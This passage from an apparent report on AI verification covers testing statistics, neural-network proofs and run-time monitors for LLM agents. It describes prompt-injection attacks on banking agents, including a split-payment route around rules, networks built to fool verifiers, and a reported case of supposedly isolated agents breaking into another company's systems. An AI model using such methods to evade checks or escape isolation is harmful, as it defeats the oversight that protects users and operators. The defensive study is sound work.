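Tests can support a claim about how often a system fails, but the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A company therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to have 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, and about 4.6/p for 99 percent confidence.

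The same formula works for hours of operation.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time needed with 1,000 systems running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | About 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft function. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the same target prompted a well-known paper on the limits of testing. Aviation authorities accept critical software based on how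 thoroughly the manufacturer verified it, rather than on a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

Testing works well for modest targets. The insulin company could test a limit of one forbidden dose per 10,000 hours with 42 pumps in a month. But the trials have to resemble real use, and the company has to repeat them after a major software update. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate. It does not cover an attacker who searches for the one input that causes a failure, which is a serious gap for software open to the public.

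A proof avoids the 3/p problem for the behavior it covers, because it includes inputs that no tester would reach. But if a glucose sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 10,000 hours, a perfect proof about the controller cannot bring the whole pump's failure rate down to one in a billion.

### A statistical certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose using statistics to certify networks that are too large to verify formally. In the first of two stages, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera.

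Two existing tools then estimate whether the system stays within the limit. The first, RoMA, takes an image that the network classifies correctly and generates many disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), before or after a standard transformation, RoMA calculates how often they would be high enough to count as a failure. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

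Suppose RoMA generates 1,000 copies of one image. The wrong answer has an average confidence of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a confidence of 0.5 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if confidence is normally distributed, about one copy in a billion would exceed it. Checking that rate by counting failures directly would take about 3 billion copies.

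The difference comes from assuming a bell curve, which 1,000 scores cannot confirm for such rare cases. The scores can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they provide little evidence about its far end. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling could miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs and so certify an unsafe system.

The paper illustrates the framework with an automatic braking system that must recognize pedestrians. It sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides that limit among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise according to how often each occurs. The paper describes this as a proof of concept, reports no measured failure rate, and leaves certification of a deployed system to future work.

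The example also has problems that a working certificate would need to solve. The limit is per hour, but the tools estimate a probability per image, and the paper does not convert one into the other. The method starts with images the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses even in perfect conditions. By the standard formula the framework uses, narrowing the margin for sampling error to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would take more than 2 billion billion images.

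RoMA has done well in easier comparisons. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1 percent of exact results and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test of a language model with typing errors, it estimated that the model would withstand 94.44 percent of the errors, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. The scores in such tests often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The language model's failure rate, near 6 percent, was also far above one in a billion.

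The certificate covers only random disturbances within the agreed range, not deliberate attacks, unfamiliar conditions or fairness. Within those limits, the first stage is useful even without RoMA, because it requires the authority to state how much risk it accepts before anyone runs a test.

### The dispute over world models

A proof about real-world harm needs a world model, the part of the guaranteed safe AI framework that describes how a system affects its surroundings. The model must be sound, meaning it excludes nothing that could happen. Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound and useful model of human psychology, natural language or other open settings. They complain that advocates argue for the importance of guarantees by stressing the danger of general AI, then rely on closed, well-understood tasks to argue that guarantees are possible.

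Defenders reply that a sound model can be approximate. An engineer who needs to keep a machine below 50 degrees only has to prove an upper bound on its temperature, not predict the exact value. The model can include events that never occur, as long as it includes every event that does.

A bound can be sound and still be useless. Suppose an automated car approaches a pedestrian who is standing one meter from its path and could step out at 2 meters per second, reaching the path in half a second. If the brakes take 0.35 seconds to act and then slow the car by 6 m/s², the car covers 0.35 × v + v²/12 meters before it stops, where v is its speed. To be safe at every distance, it must be able to stop within the 0.5 × v meters it would otherwise travel in that half second. This limits its speed to 1.8 meters per second, or 6.5 km/h.

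No city could run its traffic at that speed. If the engineer instead assumes that adults at the curb will wait, the car can drive normally, but the model is no longer sound, because adults occasionally step out. Human drivers rely on the same assumption every day. A regulator could accept it as a stated risk with an estimated frequency, but the result would then include a statistical claim about people as well as a proof about the car.

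Defenders also propose narrower tasks. A DNA synthesizer could check each order against a list of sequences that a safety board has approved, so no one would have to predict the effect of every sequence on the human body. A more ambitious plan is to model whether a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells and block any that might. Its advocates accept that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

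Another approach is to have the verifier prove only that a trusted backup could still take over after the system's next few actions, as in the aircraft designs that switch to a verified controller. A system with a guarantee still needs monitoring because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when reality departs from that model.

Machine learning may help people write these models but does not remove the need for explicit assumptions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that learned world models predict likely events well. They usually do not state the operating limits, uncertainty bounds and causal relationships that a safety argument needs. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in fog without showing how much risk rises when fog blinds a particular sensor.

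Critics have not proved that useful, sound models of open environments are impossible, but defenders have not produced one for human psychology. Some defenders concede that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The defenders' best evidence comes from railway signaling, verified operating-system software and other settings where engineers control most of the environment or can describe it with a few equations. ARIA's canceled work on energy grids and supply chains would have tested such models in harder settings.

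## Tests of whether trained networks can be checked against a model

Verification tools for neural networks check a network's behavior over whole ranges of inputs at once. In 2017 they could prove useful rules about networks with 300 neurons. They now handle some networks with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the rules they check on large networks are usually much narrower.

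### How a tool proves a rule

The user gives the tool a trained network, an input region and a required output property. For the insulin network, the region might be all glucose histories whose latest reading is below 70, and the property might be a dose of zero. The tool tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output with the property, or to find a counterexample.

A neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a very small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

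ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The rule is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The tool works out bounds layer by layer:

- Each of the two differences is between −1 and 1.
- After ReLU, each value is between 0 and 1.
- The output is therefore between 0 and 2.

An upper bound of 2 neither proves the rule nor shows a violation. The bound is too loose because it allows both differences to be 1 at once, although one is always the negative of the other.

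The tool can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU gives 0 and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the tool has proved the rule.

Larger networks may need far more cases. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs 0, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. In practice, good bounds often show that only one of the two cases is possible for a neuron, so the tool doesn't have to consider both.

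A tool can also divide the input region. In the example, halving the range of each input gives four squares, and the simple bounds prove a maximum of 1 in each. But a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### ACAS Xu and the first realistic proofs

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

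Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested cases. Earlier verification tools had managed only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and his co-authors built a new tool, Reluplex, and used it to check ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
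| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| After a weak left advisory, with a large vertical separation, the network advises "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

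The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the rule was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is already far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault because the network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A regulator would need to know who may decide that the rule was at fault rather than the network, since a manufacturer could excuse almost any violation by blaming the rule.

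All of these rules concern the network's advice, so a proof that it never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead does not show that the turn it recommends will avoid that aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggested addressing this by combining their method with the earlier work on safe regions for ACAS X.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven in 2026. The organizers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each case.

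ACAS Xu has become an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 cases that cover all ten rules, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools solved every case, including those Reluplex had left unfinished.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 rules and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, which suggests that good verification software is quickly becoming easier to build.

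The 94 percent is not a success rate for networks in general. Nearly a third of the cases came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, and both leading tools solved all of them. Without that set, the winner's share is 91 percent. Its results also varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
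| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small images, with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The winner solved all 18 cases for the largest network, but in some of them only a single pixel could change. It solved just over 60 percent of the cases for the much smaller transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models. The designers had simplified these transformers to two or three layers and let each color value change by only one step out of 255. They had also removed the cases that basic methods could settle, which partly explains the low share.

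Training a network to be easier to verify may make it less accurate. One image network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2 steps out of 255, classified 84 percent of ordinary test images correctly. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57 percent, and the share of images with both a correct answer and a proof fell from 66 to 35 percent. A regulator that demanded proof against larger changes might therefore get a product that makes more mistakes under normal conditions.

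### Errors in the verification tools

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs the tools produced.

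False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can run a supposed counterexample through the network and check whether it breaks the rule. But the organizers usually don't know whether a rule holds, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Two sets of cases partly solve this problem. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. The other contains planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and the winner made its only error there. The set of small transformers has no such check, because its designers removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in that set, far more than the winner. But ACT gave ten wrong answers in other sets, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

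An assessor who receives a report that a network is "verified" faces the same difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal avoids it by requiring a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues regard such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools routinely produce them, an assessor could at least rerun the case with a second tool that uses a different method.

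The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, originally had no well-defined syntax, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. Unlike the old version, it can also express rules that compare several runs of a network, which matters for requirements such as equal treatment of job applicants.

### The gap to large language models

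A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as the biggest network in the competition, and many are larger. Researchers have started to verify small parts of language models and small networks attached to them.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. These components determine which words the model draws on at each point. The researchers wanted to prove that a head would keep giving most weight to the same word if the numbers representing the input changed slightly. For one size of change, their method certified one head in all 60 test sentences, but certified another head, which earlier research had put in the same category, in only one sentence. When the permitted change was four times as large, the method could not certify any of the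 four heads tested.

The researchers estimate that even the largest of these changes was at most 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement word. A certificate for one sentence therefore does not cover the same sentence with a single word changed.

The researchers also checked the output of the whole model, but for calculations that pass through several layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples to their certificates and found none, but an estimate from samples is weaker than a proof. With a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41 percent of cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) is another attempt to handle bigger models, using methods for spreading large models across many processors.

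The sentence classifiers in the competition are an example of a more modest approach. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. One classifier recognizes users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, treated each resulting list as a point, and drew a box around the points. The tool then checked whether the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

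The test found a wrong answer in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. This count may overstate the danger, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof can also make the system seem safer than it is, because a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### Robustness near an example and correct behavior

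Most of the image cases test local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. For an input x and a maximum change δ, the rule is:

For every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each value, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

In one ACAS Xu test, Katz and colleagues found that changing the inputs by at most 0.05 each could alter the advice. They proved that no change of up to 0.025 per input could alter it.

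Robustness does not make an answer correct. Suppose a self-driving car's network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "empty road". A tool might prove that the network gives the same label to every slightly brighter or darker version, and the car would still hit the pedestrian. Even if the original label is right, the proof covers only images very close to that photograph.

Correct behavior is much easier to specify when a network's inputs are measurements with a clear meaning. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, and for the insulin controller, "low glucose" is a reading below 70. The rule "no pedestrian is missed" would need an input region that contains every possible image of a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula over pixels that defines this region. An engineer who had one could use it to detect pedestrians without the network.

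In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues explained that the specification for a learned component also has to cover the data and the training. They found no method for certifying such components at the time.

One way to specify a region of images is to generate them with a second network. In one set of competition problems, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. Another network estimates the distance from that image. The estimate must be close to the distance the generator received, so the tool only has to check a region defined by five inputs. The winning tool proved this rule in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12.

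This makes correct behavior checkable, but only for images the generator can produce. If it never produces a snow-covered vehicle, the proof does not cover one. The generator is therefore part of the environment assumptions, and an assessor would have to test how well its images represent real roads.

### Proofs that fail on the deployed system

Proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs.

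Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact calculation would have been at least ten times slower. Its developers measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged this did not guarantee a correct proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later showed how to efficiently find inputs for which two verification tools had given false assurances.

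Exact calculation by the tool would not fully solve the problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that a proof about a network's exact output may not hold for the rounded output of the deployed network. They built networks that detect features of their computing environment, such as the precision and order of calculations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

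They designed those networks to deceive, so the result does not show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Rounding matters most if a provider has a reason to cheat or a network's output comes very close to a limit. For honest providers, an assessor could require a margin, such as a proof that the output stays below 1.4 when the limit is 1.5, but a margin might not stop a network designed to magnify rounding errors. The assessor would also need evidence about the product's processor and software, and Szász and colleagues argue that proofs covering the real environment are much harder to compute.

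The competition had a milder version of this problem because its organizers used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input region. One tool could correctly prove a rule while another got credit for finding a supposed violation of it. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If its output breaks the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organizers do not count the result against tools that proved the rule.

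### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and European standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. An assessor has to select a method that suits the network, because some tools support only certain kinds of layers. To apply the method, the assessor has to define an input region and an output property. Good management would include repeating the analysis when the network changes.

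CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* is the draft European version, with identical content. The committee responsible for European AI standards closed a review of it in January 2023 and was still developing it at the end of 2024. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues reported in *Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) that the EU had adopted only one international standard on AI robustness, the first part of the same series, which is an overview of assessment methods that they call "highly generic". A third part, then still in development, was expected to add tests and metrics.

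Even with a method for proving robustness, an assessor still needs to know how robust a product must be. Tamponi and colleagues say that an assessment must first specify which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. The AI Act specifies neither when it calls for a system that is "as resilient as possible". Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular applications to the general ones. A standard for automatic braking, for example, could specify the amounts of glare and blur under which the system must still recognize a pedestrian.

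With those limits, an assessor could use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to organize a proof that small disturbances do not change the network's answers. The standard covers only robustness, so the insulin controller's low-glucose rule would need a different one, because that rule specifies the correct dose rather than a stable dose. Current tools can check such rules on small networks.

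## Experiments with formal rules for general-purpose agents

Verification tools cannot yet verify a whole large language model, so researchers who write formal rules for agents usually check the agent's proposed actions instead. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund $60 to customer 4417". A run-time monitor between the model and the tools checks each proposed call against the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, it usually returns the reason so that the agent can propose a different one, but it cannot make the agent finish its task.

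The design assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the outside world. That assumption can fail. The evaluator METR found that, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and broke into another company's systems.

### A refund agent with a $100 limit

Suppose that a shop lets an agent refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. The simplest rule checks each refund separately:

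- Single-refund rule: for every refund r, if amount(r) > 100, then a manager has approved r.

A customer complains twice in one day about a broken lamp, and the agent refunds $60 each time. Both refunds satisfy the rule, although the customer has received $120 without approval. A second rule closes the gap:

- Daily rule: for every customer c and every day, the sum of amount(r) over all refunds r to c that no manager has approved is at most 100.

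When the agent proposes the second refund, the monitor adds 60 to the 60 already paid, gets 120 and blocks the call. The agent then has to ask a manager.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single tool call rarely violates a rule and that the violation usually lies in the sequence of calls. Rules about sequences are harder to check. Simple temporal logic can express that one event must come before another, but as *SoK* points out, it cannot add up numbers over a period, so the daily rule needs a more expressive language.

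The monitor also needs a complete record. If a shop assistant has already refunded $60 by phone and the log omits it, the monitor's total will be wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules about sequences on recorded attacks and concludes that such rules depend on trustworthy information about where data came from.

Now suppose the agent makes a single $60 refund and falsely tells the customer that anyone who accepts a refund loses the right to return other goods. The message breaks neither rule, because both rules concern only amounts and approvals.

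### Five experiments

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user, and tests it on agents that run code, control a robot arm or drive a car. In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), GPT-4o turns policy documents into temporal rules, and a second agent uses them to judge about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents under attack.

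*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a checking program and a formal contract, then used a verifier to prove that the program meets the contract. The main test used agents in ten settings, including finance and commerce, with attackers who planted instructions in the agents' inputs or memory.

Two systems from late 2026 start from a company's written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate airline and retail policies into rules that ordinary software can check. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts, then checks each call. The tests of *Soteria* covered 207 tasks and four models.

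| Experiment | Who wrote the rules | Violations | Legitimate work | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot arm | The researchers | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79% without rules, 0% with them | Safe tasks completed: 59% without rules, 54% with them | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 90% of violated rules identified | 4.8% false alarms | About 10 model queries and 31 to 34 seconds per run |
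| Miculicich and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | A language model | Successful attacks: 52% without rules, 0% with them | Tasks completed under attack: 42% without rules, 63% with them | A model call to prepare the inputs for each check |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | A language model, using a vocabulary prepared by people | Changes that broke policy: 66% without rules, 2.6% with them | Tasks completed: 39% without rules, 48% with them | 3 microseconds per check |
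| He and colleagues | A language model, with corrections by the researchers | 100% compliance, against at most 93% for other methods | Task success 5 to 44 points above the best alternative | A proof before each task and a check of each call |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ. He and colleagues count a run as compliant if it satisfies the same rules their monitor enforces, so a working monitor almost guarantees 100 percent. Their result on task completion is more informative. The agent writes its plan in a formal language, and a proof tool checks every path through the plan. In an airline example, the tool rejects a plan that cancels a booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown part of it. A monitor alone would also block the cancellation, but perhaps only after the agent had made other changes it could not undo.

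Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which makes their result more convincing. The checked agent made only 116 changes to airline bookings, against 353 without the checks. It still completed more tasks, because a forbidden change leaves the booking database in the wrong state and the benchmark counts the task as failed. The gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the gain in completing a task on all of two, three or four attempts was statistically significant. In the retail test, violations fell from 31 to 7 percent and task completion hardly changed.

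In another test, a language model acted as the checker and read the whole conversation before each change. The agent completed about as many tasks as with the formal rules, but the runs took 74 percent longer.

The VeriGuard experiment is weak evidence for the value of proof itself. A language model that judged each action also reduced successful attacks to zero, although with Gemini 2.5 Flash the agent then completed only 40 percent of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added their safeguards one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the formal verification step.

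The response to a violation mattered more. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed nothing. Warning the agent and letting it make a new plan preserved 62 percent of tasks, but 12 percent of attacks succeeded. Warning the agent and blocking the suspicious tool call stopped every attack without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent advise a web agent during its tasks. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 68 to 81 percent on a map site. On GitLab, a site for managing code, it rose from 23 to 51 percent, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

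False alarms were common when Wang and colleagues tested the rules on code. They gave the agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, but the researchers inspected them, judged 58 harmless and let those run. Most of the unflagged programs lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for.

### Dangers the rule writers had not foreseen

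Most of these tests used new cases of known dangers. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. They used a tenth of the risky cases to develop the rules and the rest for testing, so a test might involve a new file but not a new kind of damage. Chen and colleagues designed each attack to break at least one rule that GPT-4o had extracted from policy documents, so their tests excluded harms that those documents missed. The VeriGuard and Soteria tests used published benchmarks whose attacks or policies the researchers knew in advance.

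Yu and colleagues went somewhat further by using a benchmark's airline policy that was written without any attack in mind. Their rules also worked on a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had not helped write them. That model's violation rate fell from 87 to 7 percent, although it made only 28 changes in 250 runs.

They then used AgentDojo, a set of tests of whether text planted in documents and messages can hijack an agent. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. They concede that, outside banking, several clauses specifically name what the attacks target.

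In the banking tests, the rules let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. They blocked every payment to an attacker's account, even when the planted text falsely claimed that the account holder had approved it. Without the rules, 47 percent of the standard attacks succeeded.

But the planted text could still cause a loss. In one run, the user had only asked a question, but the Llama agent sent $40,000 to a known payee in four payments of $10,000. Each payment satisfied the rules, just as each $60 refund satisfied the single-refund rule. A daily limit would have reduced the loss, and a rule that tied each payment to a specific request would have prevented it. Yu and colleagues have not tested such a rule. They also warn that an attacker could become a "known" payee by first sending the user a small payment. The AgentDojo attacks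 cannot do this.

An agent's rules can instead come from each user's request. An earlier system called Progent has a language model write new rules for every task. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking tests, 5.6 percent of attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks began with user requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". That request does not include the recipient's account, so a rule derived from it could not exclude the attacker's account.

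### Accuracy of rules that language models write

Writing rules by hand takes expert time, so most of the newer systems have a language model draft them. The survey of 38 studies cited earlier found that automatic translation often gets the meaning wrong, and the agent experiments show how this happens.

Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules for the same three agents. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules had prevented violations in all eight. For the robot arm, o1's rules caught 71 percent of hazardous actions, though the paper elsewhere gives this figure as 96 percent. Of the actions the rules stopped, 96 percent were hazardous.

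Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected the system files in the examples but not similar files elsewhere. Others were too broad. To prevent harm from spilled liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Its collision rule required the car to stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five meters.

Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent of those for the retailer in raw translations by an open model with 26 billion parameters. Automatic checks had to repair or reject these rules. One retail clause required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so the agent could never have served anyone.

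Simple software can find this kind of defect by comparing the rule with the list of tools. In a separate trial without such checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, though less often.

A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that did the opposite, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the error by running the rule on records of earlier conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

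Another error reached the final airline rules. The policy does not let passengers with basic economy tickets change flights, but it lets them upgrade their cabin. The translated rule blocked both. The hand-written rules used for comparison contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. An assessor who compares a provider's model with a second one should therefore find out whether the two were written independently and from what sources.

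Translation can also omit a requirement. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that the model never turned into rules, one on which card may receive a refund and one on exchanging an item for itself. The enforcement software had no rule to apply, so it allowed these violations without warning.

Even a perfect translator would have to choose between readings of an ambiguous policy. The airline policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", it is unclear whether the answer covers all three. Yu and colleagues found that 66 percent of the unchecked agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed a separate confirmation, and 37 percent did if one answer could cover the whole list. A regulator would have to settle such questions before comparing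 two companies' violation rates.

A proof does not remove these problems if a model writes both the program and the contract. For the refund agent, the model might misread "$100 per customer per day" as "$100 per refund" in both. The verifier would correctly prove that the program meets the contract, and the two $60 refunds would still go through. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is useful only if the user confirms that the contract matches their intent. Another team, He and colleagues, checked by hand that the rules covered each policy clause, but people also misread formal rules.

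### Verifying agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. It usually comes with a list of the permissions it needs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) sets out how to prove that a skill stays within those permissions.

Take a skill that downloads pages from one website and summarizes them. It declares two permissions: to connect to that site and to read files in a storage folder. Metere's method has three layers:

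- An analysis of the scripts lists every effect they could have. In this example, it finds that a script also writes to the storage folder, so the author must declare that permission or change the script.
- A typed gateway between the model and the tools rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared permission. "Typed" means that the programming language itself rules out passing such a call on.
- A solver searches for a sequence of up to about 100 actions in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the activity log. A run-time check covers longer sessions.

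If all three succeed, a theorem guarantees that the skill uses only the permissions it declares. The proof allows for any request the language model might make, so the guarantee holds even if planted text takes complete control of the model. But it assumes that the gateway software is correct, that every tool call passes through it, and that the analysis of the scripts misses nothing.

The theorem concerns which permissions a skill uses, so a skill can still misuse a permission it has declared. A refund skill with general permission to issue refunds could send every one to the wrong customer, and the theorem would still hold. Metere also excludes plain messages to the user, so the model could reveal confidential information in conversation or trick a person into approving a harmful action.

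The paper's accompanying software does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Its default version searches scripts for suspicious text patterns instead of using an analysis that is guaranteed to find every effect. A search for a delete command can miss a script that assembles the command's name from two pieces.

The default version also replaces the solver with a program that tries every sequence. Three declared permissions, plus "anything undeclared", give four possibilities at each step, or about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 actions. Metere says such a program can handle sequences of eight actions. Users can substitute stronger tools for both parts, so an assessor would need to know which version produced a certificate.

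Metere proposes that once a skill has a certificate, the agent should stop asking a person to approve irreversible actions within the skill's declared permissions. That would remove a safeguard against misuse of those permissions, and the proof does not address such misuse. A regulator could accept the certificate as evidence that the declared permissions are complete and still require a person to approve large payments.

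### Cedar and the proof behind it

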